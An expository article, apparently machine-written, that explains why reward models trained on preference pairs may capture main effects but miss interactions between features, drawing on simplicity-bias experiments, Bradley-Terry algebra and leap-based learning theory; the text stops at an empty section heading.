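# Simplicity bias and shortcut learning as a cause of reward models that miss interactions between features

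## Reward models, main effects and interactions

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that estimates how good the response is for that prompt. Developers use reward models to train language models, to choose the best of several responses and to filter training data. Nobody can write a formula for the quality of a condolence letter or an explanation of inflation, so a reward model learns to estimate quality from examples in which a person or a language model preferred one response to another.

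Many reward models give higher scores to responses that are long, use bullet points or decline the request, without adjusting enough for context. Length, bullet points and apologies are cues, meaning properties of a response that a network detects easily. The value of a cue depends on the request and on the rest of the answer. For example, three paragraphs help someone who wants to understand a tax rule but annoy someone who asked for the capital of Peru. One proposed explanation for this flaw is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label and to neglect features that matter only in combination. However, reward models could acquire the same flaw in other ways, and some forms of it don't show up in the usual tests.

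### Training on preference pairs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure of that name into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The data consist of preference pairs, each with a "chosen" response that the judge preferred and a "rejected" response to the same prompt. The reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the network's last internal representation of the text into one number.

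The usual training loss goes back to a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every item has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂, given the prompt x, becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

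If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95 per cent. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the judge's choice. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, falls towards zero as the chosen response's lead grows, and rises without limit as the rejected response's lead grows. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs.

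In the last step the language model under training, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards what scores well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as maximising the expected reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference policy, which is the language model as it stood before this step. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The best policy under this goal gives each response a probability proportional to

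π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Suppose a reward model adds β to the score of any answer with bullet points, whatever the question. Because of the exponential, the best policy then multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer over an otherwise equally good plain one by e, or about 2.7, for every question.

### What cancels within a pair

The Bradley-Terry formula contains only a difference of scores, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Add to every score some amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and the difference stays as it was:

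[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards that differ in this way equivalent, and show that they imply the same preferences and optimal policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise* that two such rewards also give the highest score to the same response among n responses to one prompt, and have the same accuracy on preference pairs.

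More follows from this than a harmless freedom in the scale. Split any score into a part that depends on the prompt, a part that depends on the response, and a remainder that depends on both:

r(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + h(x, y).

The term f(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. If h is zero, only g(y₁) − g(y₂) remains, and the model ranks the two responses in the same order under every prompt. If it ranks the three paragraphs above the single word "Lima" for the tax question, it also does so for the question about Peru. Every effect of the prompt on preference is therefore an interaction between prompt and response.

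The part of a reward that depends only on the prompt cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so the loss does not constrain it, but in trained reward models it can still be partly predictable. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models, and averaged the scores that Bradley-Terry reward models gave each set of 32. They then predicted these averages from the prompt alone, using a linear model on a standard text embedding. For one reward model, the predictions explained between 46 and 59 per cent of the variance on new prompts, depending on which language model had written the responses. The researchers suspect that this regularity comes from starting with a pretrained language model, or from responses such as refusals that score low whatever the prompt,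 but they call both ideas speculation.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models on groups of four rated responses per prompt, some with and some without a training signal about each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the models without that signal ordered responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1 against 75.3 per cent of pairs). But when selecting the best 30 per cent of responses from all prompts together, they kept a set that human raters had scored 0.118 points lower on a 0-to-4 scale. Pairwise accuracy, the standard measure of a reward model, cannot detect an error in f(x) and can also miss an error in how features combine.

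### Main effects and interactions

A function has an interaction between two variables, in the definition of *Function Trees* (2024), if the change that one variable produces in the function's value depends on the value of the other. Without an interaction, the function is a sum of two functions, each of which leaves one of the variables out. For two yes-or-no features z₁ and z₂, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, every possible reward has the form

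r = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + b₁₂z₁z₂.

Switching z₁ from 0 to 1 changes the reward by b₁ when z₂ is 0 and by b₁ + b₁₂ when z₂ is 1. The main effect of z₁ is the average of this change over the data. If z₂ is independent of z₁ and equals 1 half the time, the main effect is b₁ + b₁₂/2, which can be large even when b₁ = 0. An additive reward has b₁₂ = 0, so it is a weighted sum of separate features. A reward model is interaction-blind to the degree that it captures the main effects and misses the rest of the reward.

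How much of a reward counts as interaction depends on the data. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, define a "pure interaction" as variance in the outcome that no smaller set of features can explain, and they compute it for a stated distribution of the features. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measure how much a reward relies on length or tone by the coefficients of its best linear approximation, and they also note that these coefficients depend on both the reward and the test data. A claim that a reward model is "mostly additive" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the responses on which this was measured.

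### Two requirements that count only together

Take a question that asks for a conversion from pounds to kilograms. The answer is worth 1 if the number is right (z₁) and the unit is right (z₂), and nothing otherwise. This is a conjunctive criterion, a logical AND, and the reward is simply z₁z₂. Suppose that the two requirements are independent and that responses meet each of them half the time. The additive function closest to z₁z₂, in the sense of least squares, is

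−1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2.

The formula matches Lengerich and colleagues' decomposition of AND, in which each requirement has a main effect of one half and the remainder is a pure interaction. The table shows the fit next to the true reward, along with the XOR reward, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is present.

| z₁ | z₂ | AND reward | Best additive fit to AND | XOR reward | Best additive fit to XOR |
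|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

For AND, the additive fit is off by a quarter in every row, so its mean squared error is 1/16, while the variance of the reward is 3/16. The additive function therefore explains two thirds of the variance, even though the criterion gives no credit for meeting only one requirement. If responses had met the second requirement 90 per cent of the time, the best additive function would have explained about 91 per cent.

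Pairwise accuracy does not reveal this error if every test pair has a clear winner. Under the AND criterion, one response is strictly better than another only if it meets both requirements and the other does not. The additive scorer gives the better response 3/4 and the other 1/4 or −1/4, so it ranks every such pair correctly and its pairwise accuracy is 100 per cent. Its mistake is to rank an answer with the right number and the wrong unit above an answer with both wrong, when the two are equally worthless under the criterion.

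The training loss has the same gap. On strictly ordered pairs, an additive scorer can bring the Bradley-Terry loss arbitrarily close to zero by enlarging its two weights, which leaves almost no loss for an interaction term to reduce. Only pairs of equally worthless answers would provide evidence against the additive scorer, because judges would split evenly on them and the loss would pull their scores together. Datasets often leave out such ties. In one experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on the 6,667 untied pairs of a public dataset.

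The additive scorer's perfect accuracy depends on the true reward being determined by the two requirements alone. Suppose a courteous tone adds 0.3 to the true reward, independently of the rest. A curt answer with the right number and the wrong unit then has a true reward of 0, and a courteous answer with both wrong has a true reward of 0.3. The additive scorer gives the first 0.25 and the second 0.05, so it picks the wrong one. Pairwise tests can therefore reveal that a scorer misses the interaction when another feature also affects the reward, but only on pairs where the undeserved half-credit for meeting one requirement outweighs a real difference. The error can matter more when a policy is trained on the score, because the policy can get that half-credit for answers whose true reward is 0.

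### When the same feature is good and bad

An additive scorer does much worse on XOR, where the reward is z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂. The main effect of z₁ is 1 − 2 · ½ = 0, and likewise for z₂, so the best additive fit is the constant ½, which explains none of the variance. Other weights rank responses no better than chance. There are four possible pairs of a good and a bad response. If the weight on z₁ is positive, the scorer correctly ranks the response with only z₁ above the one with neither feature, but wrongly ranks the response with both features above the one with only z₂. A negative weight reverses both rankings. The weight on z₂ decides the other two pairs in the same way, so the scorer gets two of the four pairs right whatever the signs of the weights.

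For reward models, the most important case is an interaction between a feature of the prompt and a feature of the response. Let z₁ mean that the response is a refusal and z₂ that the request is harmless. The better response is a refusal if the request is harmful and a compliant answer if it is harmless, so the criterion is of the XOR type. Given one response of each kind, an additive scorer either always prefers the refusal or always prefers the compliant answer. If half the requests are harmful, it is right on half the pairs. If 80 per cent are harmful, a scorer that always prefers the refusal is right on 80 per cent of the pairs, but only because of the mix of requests. To detect this kind of interaction, a test has to balance the contexts or report results for each one separately.

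### Simplicity bias and its rivals

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell stars from moons that classified them by their position in the image, because position and shape had always gone together in training. *DynaCF* (2026) applies the idea to reward models and lists length, formatting, markers of confidence and template-like phrases among the features they use as shortcuts.

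Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules even when more complex predictive ones are available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy that feature allows. They report networks that ignored the more complex feature altogether.

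This measure distinguishes the AND example from the XOR example. In the AND example, one straight line separates the good response from the other three, so a network can learn an additive rule without losing accuracy on ordered pairs. No single line solves XOR. But in balanced XOR data neither feature predicts the label alone, so a bias towards simple features has none to favour. The bias can still do harm on XOR if the contexts are unbalanced, if a third feature happens to correlate with the label, or if training ends before the network has learned the XOR rule.

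The causal claim is that reward models miss interactions between features because gradient training favours simple features, even when the preference pairs contain enough evidence about the interaction. If so, a learner without this bias would have found the interaction given the same pairs, loss and starting network. Three rival explanations imply that it would not have.

Another possible explanation is that the problem lies in the labels. If annotators prefer the longer answer even to the question about Peru, a reward model that rewards length as such has learned its data correctly. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model trained on a widely used preference dataset as exploiting surface cues that do predict the chosen response in that dataset. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of training data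 in which the chosen responses mostly agree with the user, so the model learns to reward agreement. However, finding that a cue predicts the label does not show which explanation is right, because any competent learner should pick up a real main effect, such as the one half for each requirement in the AND example. Simplicity bias is a less likely explanation when the interaction is missing from the dataset or too rare to learn. Geirhos and colleagues similarly distinguish the opportunities for shortcuts in a dataset from the way a learner combines features.

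The training objective is another possible cause. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry score as ideally a weighted sum of quality dimensions, and criticizes preference labels for not recording which dimension decided the comparison. The criticism of labels is sound, but the Bradley-Terry formula accepts any function r(x, y), not only a weighted sum. A reward model's final layer does compute a weighted sum, but the internal features it adds up may themselves encode combinations. The score has to be additive only when designers build it that way, for example by adding up the items of a written checklist.

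The other version concerns the size of the training steps. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, work out the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss. For the final layer its length is

|σ(d) − 1| · ‖h_w − h_l‖,

where d is the chosen response's lead in score and h_w and h_l are the network's internal representations of the chosen and the rejected response. The first factor measures how wrong the model is, and the second how different the two responses look to it. Among pairs with nearly the same error, the measured gradients still grew with the distance. Pairs that test reasoning, where a right and a wrong solution may differ in a single step, lay closest together and produced the weakest updates. Dividing out the distance raised accuracy on the reasoning part of a standard benchmark by more than 5 per cent in the best cases. If two answers carry the same cues and differ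 only in whether those cues fit together, their representations may well be close, and the loss would then teach the interaction slowly for a reason that has nothing to do with its complexity. That last step is an inference, since the experiments sorted pairs by subject and by distance, and did not isolate interactions.

Pretraining is the remaining rival explanation, because a reward model starts from a language model that already represents some distinctions better than others. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words of achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to words of love and friendship.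 The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical preference data and settings, and it was already present in the word probabilities of the original language models. This is strong evidence that the starting network shapes the reward, but it does not establish whether a base model also passes on a tendency to miss interactions between features. Pretraining is also hard to separate from Xie and colleagues' explanation, because the distances between responses at the start of reward training come from the base model.

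## Experiments in which networks ignore the more complex feature

It is hard to show that a reward model ignored some feature of an answer, because nobody can list all the features. Researchers who study simplicity bias therefore often work with artificial classification data, in which they choose the features and how well each one predicts the label. Shah and colleagues ran the founding experiments.

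### Linear features and slabs

Each example in Shah and colleagues' synthetic data is a list of 50 numbers, and each number is a feature that predicts which of two classes the example belongs to. In a linear feature, one class has values between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so a single threshold separates them. In a slab feature, the classes alternate along the number line. With three slabs, one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides, much as a body temperature can signal illness by being too low or too high. Separating these classes takes two thresholds. A 5-slab feature takes four thresholds and a 7-slab feature takes six. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by this count, which is the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary.

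Every feature predicted the label perfectly by itself, so a network's accuracy could not show which features it had used. To find out, the researchers replaced one feature's value in each test example with the value from another example drawn at random, and left everything else unchanged. If accuracy falls to chance, the network depended on that feature and the others could not make up for its loss. If neither the predictions nor the underlying scores change, the network was ignoring it.

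They also built a version from real images. Each picture joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. The table gives results as AUC, which measures how well the scores separate the classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Data | Simplest feature | Other features | AUC with the simplest randomised | AUC with all others randomised |
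|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and slabs | 1 linear | 49 5-slab | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| Slabs only | 1 5-slab | 49 7-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Joined images | Digit | Vehicle | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The synthetic results held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and the image results held for four standard image classifiers. Even when a network had one linear feature and 249 complex ones, it used only the linear one. The networks could learn the complex features when the simple one was absent. With the simplest feature removed from the synthetic data, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100 per cent accuracy using the slabs, and one of the image classifiers reached 95.4 per cent on the vehicles alone.

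A reanalysis in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies the image result. It treats a network's top-ranked spectral components as its most important features and, by that measure, finds that networks generally do attend to the vehicle half. Both findings could be true if a network encodes the vehicle internally but its output doesn't depend on it. "Ignoring" a feature would then describe only the network's output.

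### A 95 per cent rule instead of a perfect one

When all features predict the label equally well, a network can rely on the simplest one without losing accuracy on data of the same kind. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature less predictive. In 10 per cent of examples, its value fell in a narrow middle band where it was unrelated to the class, so the best linear rule was right 95 per cent of the time. Each of the other 49 features, all 7-slabs, still predicted the label perfectly.

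The networks relied on the linear feature. Six fully connected networks of different sizes scored between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent on new examples. Randomising the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance, although 49 other features that each predicted the label perfectly were left intact. Such networks had learned the slabs and scored about 100 per cent when trained on the same number of examples, 40,000, without the linear feature. The researchers also tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each network and kept the one with the best validation accuracy, which would have favoured any combination that led the network to learn the slabs.

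Training accuracy was between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, well above the 95 per cent that the linear rule can reach. The networks had therefore fitted most of the ambiguous training examples, but in a way that did not generalise to new ones. This is the clearest case for the causal claim about reward models, because the data contained ample evidence for the better rule and the networks still failed to learn it. However, the cue was very strong, and the experiment does not show what happens when a cue is right 60 or 70 per cent of the time.

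### Why the slab weight hardly grows

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem for a simplified case. One input coordinate is linear, with the value +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A second is a 3-slab, which is 0 for one class and +1 or −1 with equal probability for the other. The remaining coordinates are noise. A network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent from small random weights, soon classifies almost every new example correctly. By then, its weights on the linear coordinate are larger than those on the slab by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of coordinates, and the slab weights have barely changed.

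In the proof, the difference comes from how gradient descent updates the hidden units. At each step, a unit's weight on a coordinate changes in proportion to the average of label times value over the examples that activate the unit. For the linear coordinate this product is always 1, so every example pushes the weight in the same direction. For the slab, the pushes from the +1 and −1 examples cancel unless the unit already has some weight on the slab, which makes it respond to one side more than the other. That weight starts out tiny, so the net push is small. The theorem covers only a fixed number of early steps, with only the first layer trained, so the evidence that networks keep ignoring the slab comes from the experiments.

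Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, give a definition that does not require anyone to name the features beforehand. A model f has the bias if there is a projection P onto a small number of directions in the input space such that

f(Px⁽¹⁾ + P⊥x⁽²⁾) ≈ f(x⁽¹⁾)

for any two examples x⁽¹⁾ and x⁽²⁾, where P⊥ keeps everything that P discards. In words, one can swap out all of an example except those few directions and the output stays nearly the same. The definition adds that a second model, trained only on the discarded part, must also reach high accuracy. Without that condition, a network that sensibly disregarded noise would count as biased. Morwani and colleagues report that networks trained on two sets of real photographs meet the definition. They also prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, if its training converges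 and some technical conditions hold, ends up depending on the single linearly separable coordinate alone, however many complex ones there are.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, are a common way to improve reliability and help when the networks make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues raised the noise in the linear feature until single networks scored 75 per cent. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks also scored 75 per cent, because every member had learned the same linear feature and failed on the same examples. On data made only of 5-slabs, where no feature was simpler than the rest, different networks relied on different slabs, and ensembles of ten improved accuracy by about 20 per cent.

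Adversarial training adds small perturbations to the training examples, chosen to cause errors. In one test, the classes were separated by narrow gaps in the simpler features and wide gaps in the more complex ones, so a network needed both kinds of feature to resist large perturbations. The networks withstood small perturbations by combining several of the simple features. With larger perturbations, training failed and accuracy fell to 50 per cent. On the joined images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from about zero to at least 98 per cent, but the classifiers still ignored the vehicles.

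Morwani and colleagues had more success with an ensemble. They removed the directions that earlier members used from the inputs before training later members, and the ensemble withstood random noise better. However, this method changes the input, so to use it on a reward model, a developer would need a way to remove a cue from a text without removing its content.

### Texture, shape and groups of unequal difficulty

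Geirhos and colleagues give a wider account of shortcut learning that covers such results. In their example from vision, standard image classifiers label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a real attribute of animals and is usually enough to classify ordinary photographs, but recognising an object depends on a combination of attributes, possibly a very nonlinear one. They compare this error with blocking in animal learning, where an animal that has learned that a light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally good signal does too. A network trained to discriminate between classes can learn any feature that suffices for the dataset, and tests on similar data cannot reveal which feature it learned.

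Simplicity bias can do harm even when the data contain no shortcut. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, studied datasets with two groups of equal size, one easier to classify than the other. They measured the gap in test accuracy between the groups, first with a separate network trained on each group and then with one network trained on both. In one task the network had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals in the easy group and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the hard one. Across 30 such tasks, joint training multiplied the gap by 1.19 (± 0.12) for ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. For LeNet, an older and smaller network, joint training shrank the gap to 0.84 times its original size, perhaps because LeNet learned neither group well.

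This setting is closer to a reward model's than Shah and colleagues' is, because what separates the two classes depends on the kind of example, just as what makes an answer good depends on the kind of request. By analogy, a reward model might do worse than it could on requests whose standard of quality is complicated, even if the preference data contain plenty of them. The effect was modest, though, and using a wider ResNet-18 nearly eliminated it. In another test, on photographs of faces, collecting more examples for the group with the worst accuracy narrowed the gap.

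### Optimiser, architecture or data

A different training algorithm or better data might remove simplicity bias, depending on which one causes it. According to *SimBa* (2024), researchers first attributed the bias mainly to stochastic gradient descent, whose noise steers training towards flat regions of the loss, which tend to correspond to simpler functions. Later studies also traced it to the architecture, specifically to normalisation layers, residual connections and the common ReLU activation function.

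Evidence that the architecture contributes to simplicity bias comes from untrained networks. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes an experiment that estimated how likely a network with random weights would be to compute each function, given that it fitted the training data. These estimates correlated well with how often gradient descent found each function. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also describes the preference for simple functions as present before training. Teney and colleagues have designed activation functions that favour complex functions, which would be impossible if the optimiser alone caused the bias.

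Shah and colleagues' own checks do not clearly show whether the bias comes from gradient descent or from the architecture. Networks relied on the simplest feature with every combination of three optimisers and four activation functions. All three optimisers follow gradients, however, so the comparison cannot rule out gradient descent as the cause. The effect was the same with tanh as with ReLU, so ReLU is not necessary for it. Morwani and colleagues' theorem suggests that the question is badly posed, because the bias comes from gradient descent and the architecture together. In their setting, gradient descent leads to the classifier with the largest margin for a given size of weights, and the architecture determines how large the weights must be to represent each function. A linear rule needs only small weights.

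The loss function contributes too. According to Geirhos and colleagues, cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. The Bradley-Terry loss is a cross-entropy on the difference between two scores, so the same should apply to reward models. This explains why a network would ignore a second perfectly predictive feature. It explains the noisy case less well, because there the ambiguous examples kept the loss up until the network found some way to fit them.

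Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that networks may merely favour patterns that are common in the data, and that common patterns in nature happen to be simple. Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because every synthetic example contained both the linear feature and the slabs, and in the noisy case the slabs were more reliable than the linear feature.

The amount of data also affects which feature a network uses. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting the bits needed for both the rule and its errors. A complex rule takes more bits to state, but those bits are counted only once, while a simple rule's errors keep adding bits as the number of examples grows. With enough data, the complex rule gives the shorter total description,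 and Kasetty and colleagues found that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark switched features in the predicted order. If two rules predict equally well, the simpler one gives the shorter description however much data there is.

Shah and colleagues' noisy case is hard to explain on this account. The linear rule leaves one bit of uncertainty in a tenth of the 40,000 examples, or 4,000 bits in all. A 7-slab rule leaves none and needs only five more thresholds, at a rough guess ten bits each. An ideal compressor would have switched to the slab rule long before 40,000 examples, but the networks did not. Either a slab is far more complex for a network than its short description suggests, or training stopped at a solution that was not the best available.

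Reward models start from pretrained language models, so it matters whether pretraining can stop a network from ignoring a complex feature. Shah and colleagues trained a network on slabs alone, blended its weights with random ones, and continued training on data that included a linear feature. When at least half of the blend was random, the final network used only the linear feature. When it started entirely from the slab-trained weights, it still relied partly on the slabs but also began to use the linear feature. Pretraining that has already taught a network the complex feature therefore offers only partial protection.

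### From slabs to interactions

None of the synthetic data described so far contains an interaction that a network could have missed. A slab is a complicated function of one coordinate. Moreover, the coordinates in Morwani and colleagues' theorem are independent once the label is given, and they note that Shah and colleagues' datasets belong to the same family. For such data the log-odds of the label are

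log [P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = −1 | x)] = c + Σᵢ log [qᵢ(xᵢ | 1) / qᵢ(xᵢ | −1)],

where qᵢ(xᵢ | y) is the distribution of coordinate i in class y and c is a constant. The ideal score is a sum with one term for each coordinate, which makes it an additive reward in the sense used for reward models. A network that ignores the slabs drops terms from this sum. It does not fail to combine features.

The theorem's mechanism would extend to XOR interactions. In balanced XOR data, each feature is uncorrelated with the label, as a 3-slab is, so early gradient updates to its weight would cancel out and the network could learn a simpler cue first. With AND, each feature is correlated with the label, so its weight would grow from the start. This argument predicts that networks will have trouble learning XOR-type criteria and much less trouble with AND-type ones, but it is an extrapolation from a proof about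 slabs.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) provides direct evidence that networks can ignore the more complex feature. Its experiments use parity, the extension of XOR to more than two inputs. Each feature is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of those bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Knowing all but one of the hidden bits gives no information about the label, so parity depends entirely on the interaction between them. Paren trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, and plain multilayer networks on data that contained several such features at once.

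In one experiment, five weak features each agreed with the label 60 per cent of the time, and one strong feature always did. The shortest weak features had two bits, only one of which mattered, so they were the simplest kind of main effect. With 8,000 training examples, both architectures learned to use the strong feature when it was a parity of six bits, and failed only when it had seven. In another experiment, a four-bit parity that agreed with the label 85 per cent of the time competed with a second parity of three to six bits. With 80,000 examples or more, both architectures used whichever feature predicted better. A simple predictive feature does not always keep a network from learning an interaction, even a large one. But the one-bit cues were much weaker than Shah and colleagues' 95 per cent feature, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

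Competition from the weak features may still have made the strong parity harder to learn. Without weak features, both architectures had reliably learned a parity of eight bits from 8,000 examples. When the weak features were parities of two or three bits, the networks failed at a strong parity of only five bits. On a simple reading of simplicity bias, the simplest weak features should have done the most damage, but they did the least. However, longer weak parities also add random bits that the network has to disregard, so the experiment doesn't isolate competition as the cause.

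The transformers had more trouble than the multilayer networks with large parities, and often did worse when every training example was new than when a set of 8,000 was repeated. Paren attributes the difficulty to a stronger simplicity bias, which also made the transformers better at learning from noisy labels. The comparison is loose, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes the bias more specifically, as a preference for functions of low sensitivity, whose output seldom changes when a single input bit flips. The two kinds of criterion also differ in sensitivity. Averaged over the four possible inputs, one of the two possible flips changes the output of AND, the same as for a rule that uses a single feature, while both flips change the output of XOR. A transformer with this bias would therefore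 have more trouble learning when a refusal is right or wrong (XOR) than learning that a number and its unit must both be correct (AND).

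## How long training takes to learn an interaction

Networks can learn interactions between features, as the experiments with parities show, but some interactions take much more training than others. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) began a theory that predicts how much more. The theory describes networks that start from random weights, so it applies only indirectly to reward models, which start from pretrained language models. But it quantifies how much harder combinations of features are to learn than single features, and the number for combinations of two is surprisingly low.

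### Writing a reward as a sum of products

The theory codes a yes-or-no feature as +1 for yes and −1 for no, instead of 1 and 0. Every function of such features is a weighted sum of products of different features. No feature needs to occur twice in a product, because its square is always 1. In this coding, the conjunctive and XOR-type criteria for two features are

AND = (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂) / 4

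XOR = (1 − x₁x₂) / 2.

If the features are independent and each is +1 half the time and −1 otherwise, products of different sets of features are uncorrelated. A single feature is then a main effect, and a product of two or more is a pure interaction. AND of two features contains the two main effects and their product, all with equal weight, while XOR contains only the product. XOR is the smallest case of parity, since the product of k features is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are −1.

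In the theory, a network receives d features, and the target depends on only a few of them. The network has to learn which ones matter and how they combine. Abbe and colleagues asked which targets a network with one hidden layer can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. The answer depends on whether the target has what they call the merged-staircase property, which means that its products of features can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature.

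The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has the property because each product adds one feature to the previous term. The product x₁x₂x₃ by itself lacks the property because it introduces three features at once. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ also lacks it, because x₃x₄ introduces two features at once. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property even though it contains a four-way interaction.

Abbe and colleagues proved that the property is necessary for learning from about d examples in their setting. It is also sufficient, apart from a set of exceptions so small that randomly chosen weights would never produce one. Some of these exceptions are symmetric functions. AND is also symmetric in its two features, but this should not be a problem, because AND depends only on how many requirements a response meets, which a network can compute with equal weights on both features.

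### The leap

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the theory to targets without the property. The leap of a target is the largest number of new features that any one product brings in, when the products stand in the most favourable order. If the products use the sets of features S₁, …, S_m, then

Leap = min over orders of max over i of |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|.

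A target with the merged-staircase property has a leap of 1, XOR has a leap of 2, and a parity of k features has a leap of k. The conjecture is that a target with leap k takes on the order of d^max(k−1, 1) training steps, up to logarithmic factors, when every step uses a new example.

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of all d inputs, with random starting weights of about 1/√d in size. If the target is the product of k features, the average gradient for the weight on x₁ is proportional to the product of the weights on the other k − 1 features, so it is of order d^(−(k−1)/2). The gradient from a single example is noisy, and detecting an average effect of size ε in that noise takes about 1/ε² examples. With one example per step, setting ε to the size of the average gradient gives about d^(k−1) steps. A linear term (k = 1) takes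 about d steps rather than the constant number this formula gives, because the noise disturbs all d weights.

The table applies this to a network with 1,000 inputs.

| Leap k | Example | Average push at the start | Order of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | x₁x₂ | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| 3 | x₁x₂x₃ | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 0.00003 | 1,000,000,000 |

These figures omit constants and logarithms, so a two-way product could still take several times as long to learn as a linear term (the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7). The large jump in training time comes between two features and three, so the theory gives little support to the idea that networks neglect all interactions. If a reward depends on two features that the network receives directly, and the training data contain enough examples, the network should learn the interaction about as readily as a main effect.

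Learning smaller products also helps the network learn larger ones. The term x₁x₂ changes the weight for x₂ at a rate proportional to the weight for x₁, so this rate is no longer tiny once the network has learned x₁. The parity x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 4, but adding x₁x₂ to the target lowers the leap to 2. With 1,000 inputs, this reduces the predicted number of training steps from a billion to a thousand.

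In a simulation, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs on the sum of four terms: x₁ and the products of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 features. The test error fell in sharp drops separated by long plateaus as the network learned the terms one at a time, in that order.

During a plateau, the error gives little sign that a drop is coming. Abbe and colleagues studied narrow networks learning a single product of normally distributed inputs. They proved that if training of the first layer stops too early, by only a logarithmic factor, the network does scarcely better than a constant guess, even if the output layer is then fitted perfectly. A developer who stops when the loss flattens could therefore miss an interaction that the network was close to learning.

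### Why AND is easier than XOR

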